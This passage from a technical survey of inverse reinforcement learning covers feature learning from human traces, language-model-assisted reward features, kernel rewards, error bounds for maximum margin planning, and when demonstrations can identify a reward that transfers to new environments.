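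A trace doesn't need numerical labels, because the order of its states is enough. A neural network φ assigns each state a feature value, and the model gives the first of two states, s and s′, the higher value with probability

exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

Training raises this probability for every pair of states taken in the order of the trace. It also pushes the feature toward one common value at the start of all traces and another at the end. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 states. A trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs, and ten give 7,410. These pairs are far from independent, but they provide direct information about the feature, whereas a demonstration provides it only through the expert's choices.

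The full procedure begins when someone pushes the robot off its planned path:

1. Check whether the known features can explain the push. In one version, the program looks for an easier push that would have changed the known features in the same way. If there is a much easier one, the person was probably trying to change something else.
2. If they can't explain it, ask for about ten traces, train a new feature on them and add it with a weight of zero.
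3. Compare the feature sums of the original path with those of the pushed path, and adjust the weight of the feature that changed most.
4. Plan a new path.

The reward is still a weighted sum, as in MMPBoost, but the nonlinear features come from a person instead of from the planner's mistakes. In the two-object example, someone could teach the product ab by starting near both objects and moving away. They would have to know already that being near both objects matters, whereas MMPBoost and FIRL had to learn this from the demonstrations.

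Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a MaxEnt neural network on a real seven-joint robot arm, using a raw state of 27 numbers. In each of three tasks, both methods knew all but one of the features. FERL received one to ten traces plus corrections, and the network received the same number of demonstrations as FERL received traces. The demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 states, and the researchers took care to make them informative.

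FERL's reward was closer than the network's to the true reward on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, whatever the amount of data. Its error fell as the number of traces grew, while the network's showed no such trend. Paths planned with FERL's reward were also better for 100 random pairs of start and goal. These tests cover states far from the training data, though most of the tests used the same arrangement of objects.

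The true reward was a weighted sum of the known features and the one being taught, the form FERL assumes. The network had to discover both the feature and its weight. The experiment therefore shows how much it helps to be told which feature is missing, when a person can identify it. The number of traces needed also rises with each missing feature, so three would need about thirty.

Twelve people who had never used FERL then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Rewards built on their features still had lower errors than the network trained on expert demonstrations from the real arm. But nearly all the participants were young men with technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Traces are harder to make for abstract features like comfort, or for constraints that apply suddenly at a boundary.

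A later version, described in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), starts with no features. The person teaches each feature and then gives a few demonstrations to set the weights. This method outperformed the neural network most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

### Selecting features from a list of products

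FERL needs a person to spend time teaching it each feature. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select features without a teacher. Their candidates are the state variables and all products of two of them, including squares. With d variables, there are d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 14 for four variables. If a policy matches the expert's averages for all the candidates, its states have the same mean and covariance as the expert's.

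The MaxEnt formula computes a trajectory's probability from its features. The method uses this formula in reverse to pick a subset of the candidate features. It estimates a trajectory's log probability from how densely the demonstrated states cluster around each state along it, then keeps the candidates whose totals along trajectories correlate most strongly with this estimate. Ordinary MaxEnt learning then sets their weights.

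The table shows the average true reward that the resulting policies earned in ten test runs on three standard control problems.

| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Hand-picked | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected automatically | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

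Including the products helped in all three problems, but selecting among them made a large difference only in CartPole. The method used 200 expert trajectories for Pendulum and CartPole and 100 for Acrobot. Baimukashev and colleagues did not vary these numbers, so the results don't show whether selection reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

The ranking also does not use the options the expert rejected. In the two-object example, the expert visits "both objects" once and "neither" once, so the two demonstrations look equally probable, which leaves no variation for a feature to correlate with. The program also scores each candidate feature separately, so it can miss one that is useful only alongside another, much as a greedy tree can.

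### Language models that mark or write features

A person can identify relevant features with much less effort through language than through a set of traces. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the state, and marks each state component as relevant or irrelevant. This addresses a problem with FIRL and GPIRL, which could detect irrelevant features only from the demonstrations.

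The reward is a neural network that takes the state and the instruction as inputs. Training adds a penalty to the MaxEnt objective:

λ Σ |r(s with component j changed) − r(s)|,

summed over the demonstrated states and the components marked irrelevant. The change is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reward were a weighted sum, the average penalty for component j at each state would be λ|wⱼ|/2. The penalty would then act like the Laplace prior in the sparse version of MaxEnt, but only on the weights that the language model considers irrelevant.

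Deleting these components would be simpler, but a single wrong mark would then remove information the reward depends on. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh the mark.

Some instructions are ambiguous. "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. The program therefore gives a second language model, GPT-5, both the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints. If the demonstrated path bends around the table, the model can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the table". If several readings fit, it returns all of them, and each becomes a training example.

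Hwang and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm handing over a mug, in simulation and on a real robot. The state had 19 components, and the simulated preferences combined five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. Each feature could be good, bad or irrelevant, which gives 242 preferences when at least one matters. They report that their method outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15% and used up to 4.7 times less data. These are best cases, and the earlier methods also received instructions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much data the method saves over GPIRL or FIRL. The method also needs state components that a language model can interpret, such as the position of the laptop.

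A language model can also write the whole reward function as code. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use one in an evolutionary search for a reward function that explains the expert's trajectories. The search repeatedly modifies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Code can express any conjunction or threshold, and a person can read and test it, so the method, like FIRL's successors, addresses both the problem of searching a huge set of combinations and that of understanding the result. They report accurate rewards and strong policies in simulated robot control, instruction-following in a gridworld and tasks on Android phones.

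### Kernel rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent kernel methods have mostly extended nonlinear rewards to new settings. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, studied games with so many players that each one responds to the distribution of the whole population, as drivers respond to traffic. Most earlier methods for these games modeled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. In a simulated routing game where preferences reverse from one state to another, the error in the recovered policy was more than ten times smaller with the kernel reward than with a linear reward of similar size. The two-object example has a similar reversal, since being near object 1 is bad unless object 2 is also near. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses a kernel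 reward for games whose players maximize their long-run average reward, and includes linear rewards as a special case.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like GPIRL, puts a GP prior on the reward with a relevance weight for each feature, and applies it to a lunar lander and a highway task. The prior mean is −1 instead of GPIRL's zero, which makes an agent less likely to prefer unfamiliar states merely because the familiar ones have negative rewards. Unlike GPIRL, the method has no separate step that fits the kernel's settings by marginal likelihood. Such a step would let the data identify irrelevant features.

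The same work defines a GP prior for Atari games directly on screen images of 84 by 84 pixels. Its kernel compares small patches at matching positions, the changes between successive frames and the overall layout. The designer no longer has to list features of the screen, but still has to decide what makes two screens similar and specify features of the actions by hand.

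## What theory says about data needs and transfer (2007–2026)

Experiments show how a learned cost performed on particular maps, robots and games. Mathematical results are more general. Some bound the error on new examples of the same kind, and others identify which rewards remain possible even after unlimited demonstrations. The main error bounds for MMP date from 2007 and apply only to linear costs.

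### Bounds for linear maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, analyzed linear MMP as an algorithm that receives one training example at a time. For example t, the program plans with its current weights w_t and incurs a loss L_t, which measures how far the plan strays from the demonstration. It then takes one subgradient step. Let r_t(w) be the example's term in the MMP objective, which is the demonstration's cost under w minus the cost of the best loss-augmented plan. For a fixed weight vector w*, the losses over T examples satisfy

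Σ L_t ≤ Σ r_t(w*) + λT‖w*‖² + (1 + ln T)/λ,

where λ sets the penalty on long weight vectors. With the best choice of λ, the last two terms add up to 2‖w*‖√(T(1 + ln T)). (The paper prints this without the factor 2, which does not follow from the line before it.) This sum grows more slowly than T, so over many examples the average loss approaches a level no higher than the average of r_t(w*).

If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the program can average its weight vectors w_t and use the result on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new example is then at most

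(1/T) Σ r_t(w_t) + √((2/T) ln(1/δ)).

If the loss is between 0 and 1, the second term at 95% confidence is 0.39 with 40 examples and 0.14 with 301, the number of examples in the MMPBoost driving experiment. By the regret bound, the first term exceeds the average of r_t(w*) by at most 0.68‖w*‖ with 40 examples and 0.30‖w*‖ with 301. But the driving examples all came from the same few kilometers, so they were not independent.

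Neither bound contains the number of states, actions or possible paths. The planner searches the map, and the learner receives only the difference between two feature sums, a vector with one entry per feature regardless of the map's size. Most earlier bounds for this kind of problem had a factor of log b, where b is the number of bits to predict, which for a path is one per state-action pair.

Path length can still affect the bound. The theorem assumes feature vectors with norm at most 1, but bounds of this type depend on the norm of the subgradient, so the limit must hold for the features summed over a whole path. If those sums have norms up to 100, rescaling them to meet the limit multiplies the term with ‖w*‖ by 100.

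Ratliff and colleagues also considered inexact subgradients. If each has a relative error of at most κ, the upper bound on the long-run average loss is multiplied by 1/(1 − κ), an increase of about 11% for κ = 0.1. They note that an approximate planner does not supply exactly the kind of subgradient this proof requires.

Both bounds compare the learner with a fixed linear cost, so they are useful only if some linear cost is good. In the two-object example, the slacks of the two demonstrations sum to at least 2 for any weights. The average of r_t(w*) is therefore at least 1, and the bound holds even if the planner chooses the wrong cell every time.

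### Why the bounds do not cover boosting

The proofs assume that the features are chosen in advance. MMPBoost trains each new feature on the same demonstrations it later uses to set the weights, so the vector w* would refer to features that did not exist before the data arrived. The bounds do not depend on the number of features, so in principle they also cover MMP with a kernel whose settings are fixed, but they do not cover trees selected using the data.

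The bound depends on λ, the weight on a penalty for long weight vectors, and LEARCH has no such penalty. The averaging step also fails, even for the log-linear variant, because its objective is not convex. Averaging the weights of several log-linear costs gives their geometric mean, whose objective value can be higher than the average of the original values. Theorem 3.1 does not replace the bound, because it covers only a single exact step on the training objective.

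In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues wrote that they were working to extend the theory of boosting to the exponentiated algorithm. They said they had accepted weaker guarantees because a comparison with the best function in a class can mean little if the class contains no good function.

Held-out paths can still bound the average loss of any cost function. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the paths are independent, then with probability 1 − δ the true average loss exceeds the average over m held-out paths by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). For 100 paths and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.12. The bound applies only to future paths from the same distribution, but a robot may have to plan in a different environment.

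### Rewards with the same optimal policy

Demonstrations in one environment cannot rule out bonuses that cancel out along every path. To construct such a bonus, choose any number φ(s) for each state s, and add

γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s)

to the reward, where E[φ(s′)] is the expected value of φ at the next state. Along a path, the φ of each new state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounts match, so the two cancel. Only −φ at the starting state remains. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, and the optimal policy stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping.

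For example, let an agent move from state 1 to either state 2 or state 3. Both lead to state 4, which leads back to state 1. The discount is 1/2, and the true reward is 1 on road and 0 on grass. Let φ be 2 at state 4 and 0 elsewhere.

| State | Terrain | Next state | True reward | Added term | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Road | 4 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
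| 3 | Grass | 4 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | Road | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Starting from state 1, one trip around the loop adds 0 + ½·1 + ¼·(−2) = 0. The expert has a choice only at state 1. States 2 and 3 both lead to state 4, so the choice depends only on the difference between their rewards. That difference is 1 under both reward functions, so the expert behaves the same way under each.

Suppose the path to state 2 closes and a new one opens from state 1 to state 4. States 3 and 4 both lead back to state 1. Under the true reward, the agent should go to state 4, which is road. Under the altered reward, it goes to state 3, because state 3 has reward 1 and state 4 has −1. It then collects no true reward, while an optimal agent collects 1 on every second step. Starting from state 1, the expected value difference is 2/3.

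This is compatible with a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, under which potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Their bonus, γφ(s′) − φ(s), depends on the state the agent reaches. A reward learned for states and actions instead contains fixed numbers that cancel under the training transitions but may not cancel under others.

The problem can also arise on a new map, even if the robot moves exactly as before. A reward defined on features depends on which feature values lie next to each other, and this differs from map to map.

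Cao and colleagues described the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. If π(a|s) is the MaxEnt expert's probability of choosing action a, rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

They proved that for any function V of the state, exactly one reward makes π the optimal policy with value V. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknowns and the policy provides only n(k − 1) constraints, which leaves n unknowns free. Setting V to zero gives the reward log π(a|s), which fits the demonstrations perfectly but only restates what the expert did in the training environment.

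### Observing the expert in more than one environment

A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues considered two MaxEnt experts with the same reward but different transitions or discounts. If the environments differ enough that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both policies unchanged, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. This constant does not affect behavior in an infinite-horizon discounted problem.

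The two four-state maps do not meet this condition. The first shows the difference in reward between states 2 and 3, and the second between states 3 and 4. But the agent passes through state 1 on every loop of both maps, so the reward of state 1 can still take any value. Even when the condition holds, if the environments are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

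In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) measured how different two environments are by the principal angles between two linear subspaces, one for each environment. Each subspace consists of the reward terms that demonstrations in that environment cannot rule out. Principal angles extend the angle between two planes to subspaces of any dimension. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. They proved that the larger the second angle is, the better a reward learned from both experts transfers to a new environment. For the two four-state maps, the second angle is also zero because both subspaces contain the term that changes only the reward of state 1.

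With a single expert, exact transfer to every environment near the training one is impossible, however small the changes, unless one reduces the dimension of the reward class. Approximate transfer is easier. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a companion theorem that rewards transfer locally if the largest principal angle is small. It also uses these angles to design its test environments, so that some sets differ uniformly and others unevenly.

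These theorems assume a MaxEnt expert, whose choice probabilities show how much better one action is than another. An expert who always takes the best action shows which action is best but not how much better it is. For that case, Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Jiang and Singh, who showed that observing the expert in suitably chosen environments can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant.

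LEARCH and MMPBoost can train on several maps at once, which gives them some of this benefit, although MMP is not designed to recover a true reward. Levine and colleagues learned each objectworld reward on a single grid.

### Deadlines and waiting

A known deadline can also remove the ambiguity if the reward does not change over time. A MaxEnt expert's choices depend only on immediate rewards when one step is left, but also on the next step's rewards when two steps are left. Comparing the expert's behavior at different times can therefore separate immediate rewards from future ones.

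*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), gives an exact condition for recovering the reward when moves are deterministic and there is a single starting state. When the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other and the horizon is long enough, the policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. The horizon is long enough if it is twice the time after which the agent could be at any state-action pair. A program can check the loop condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

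Every loop in the original four-state map has length 3, so the map fails the test. An option to wait in one state would add a loop of length 1 and make the reward identifiable. Grids have a similar problem if the agent must move up, down, left or right at every step, because it then alternates between black and white cells, as on a chessboard. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting 1 from that of every white cell changes the total reward by the same amount for all paths with the same start and length. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze, and recommend letting the mouse stay still.

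Random transitions can make a reward impossible to infer from behavior. For example, if every action is equally likely to lead to any state, a reward that depends only on the state has no effect on what the agent does. Cao and colleagues extended the deadline result to random transitions where the available actions differ enough in their effects.

They also found a condition that needs no deadline and applies to rewards that depend only on the state. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. With deterministic moves, the policy determines such a reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. In the original four-state map, only states 2 and 3 are linked. Adding a wait action in every state would link all four.

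### How much data identification takes

The theorems above assume that the expert's choice probabilities are known exactly, but a real learner has to estimate them. Because the reward formula contains log π, an error in the estimated log probability passes directly into the reward.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, bound this error for one state and one time step. If the expert takes an action with a probability of at least 0.2, the bound on the error in that action's log probability, at 95% confidence, is 2.1 after 100 observed choices, 0.27 after 1,000 and 0.07 after 10,000. Rarer actions need more data. With 20 demonstrations of a robot task, a learner cannot observe close to this many choices in every state.

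Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner needs at least on the order of n log n samples to recover a suitable reward for a problem with n states if it must also estimate the transitions from observed trajectories.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more demanding goal, which is to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert. They assume a fixed number of steps H and a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. With S states, A actions, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the hardest problems require on the order of

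(H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors.

For a grid the size of objectworld, with 1,024 states, 5 actions, 8 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the expression is about 270 billion, ignoring an unspecified constant. GPIRL learned a good objectworld reward from 128 demonstrated steps, but its task was different. It was given the transitions, had to find only one reward that produced good plans, and assumed that states with similar features have similar rewards. The bound covers the worst case for a reward table without that assumption.

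The estimation target also depends on the available data. Without a simulator, *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) estimates a subset and a superset of the compatible rewards, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes as the tightest such sets obtainable from a fixed data set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that estimating the set of rewards consistent with an expert and additional, less skilled demonstrators requires more samples than estimating the set for the expert alone.

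### Fewer rewards to choose from

Assumptions about the form of the reward can reduce both the ambiguity and the data needed. Shehab and colleagues studied rewards that may change at every time step. The ambiguity is even greater for these rewards because V can differ at each step.

They assume, among other things, that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backward from the deadline, extending the current interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, and then begins a new interval. They proved that it runs in polynomial time and finds the smallest possible number of changes.

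They also assume that the rewards at all time steps are weighted sums of the same few features, which nobody has to specify beforehand. If a driver cares only about road and grass but weighs them differently over a hundred steps, all hundred reward vectors are combinations of the same two features. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix, its rank is the number of features. Finding the compatible matrix of lowest rank is hard, so the program minimizes the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. Shehab and colleagues report that, in several gridworlds, the resulting rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods.

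The primitive features in earlier sections restrict the reward in a similar way. Suppose the reward in the four-state map may depend only on terrain. The added term is 0 at state 1 and +1 at state 3, but both are grass, so no function of terrain can represent it. The same holds for every other harmful term, because matching the expert's choice requires adding the same amount to states 2 and 3. State 2 is road and state 3 is grass, so a function of terrain that does this must be constant. The learned reward therefore sends the agent to the road when the map changes.

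If the agent's coordinates are added as features, all four states can be distinguished, so a deep enough tree, a large enough network or a GP with a short length scale can represent the altered reward as easily as the true one. The demonstrations fit both equally well. Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features does not significantly change the identification problem. This holds for a flexible function of features that distinguish all the states, but not when different states share the same features.

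This argument is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. It implies that a richer class of costs can fit the training environment better but transfer worse. The added flexibility removes errors like those linear costs make near the two objects, but it also allows rewards that differ only outside the training environment.

A flexible learner can still pick a reward that transfers well. If GPIRL treated the four states as unrelated, its prior would pull the rewards of states 1 and 4 to zero and make the reward of state 3 negative. The agent would then correctly choose state 4 on the changed map. But that choice would come from the prior, and another prior could lead to the opposite choice. GPIRL's good transfer on objectworld and highways likewise depended on a kernel that suited those rewards, with relevance weights that could discount misleading features.

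Restricting the features is also risky. If state 3 were next to a cliff, a reward function based only on terrain could not give it a lower reward than state 1. The designer would have to add a feature for cliffs. A coordinate would be a poor substitute because it would mark one location instead of cliffs in general.

The ambiguity also differs from the overfitting that Ratliff and colleagues measured on Crusher's terrain. More paths at the same site can reduce overfitting by averaging out chance variation in the data, but they cannot rule out a cost term that leaves the expert's behavior there unchanged. Ruling it out requires demonstrations at a site where the term would change the expert's choice.
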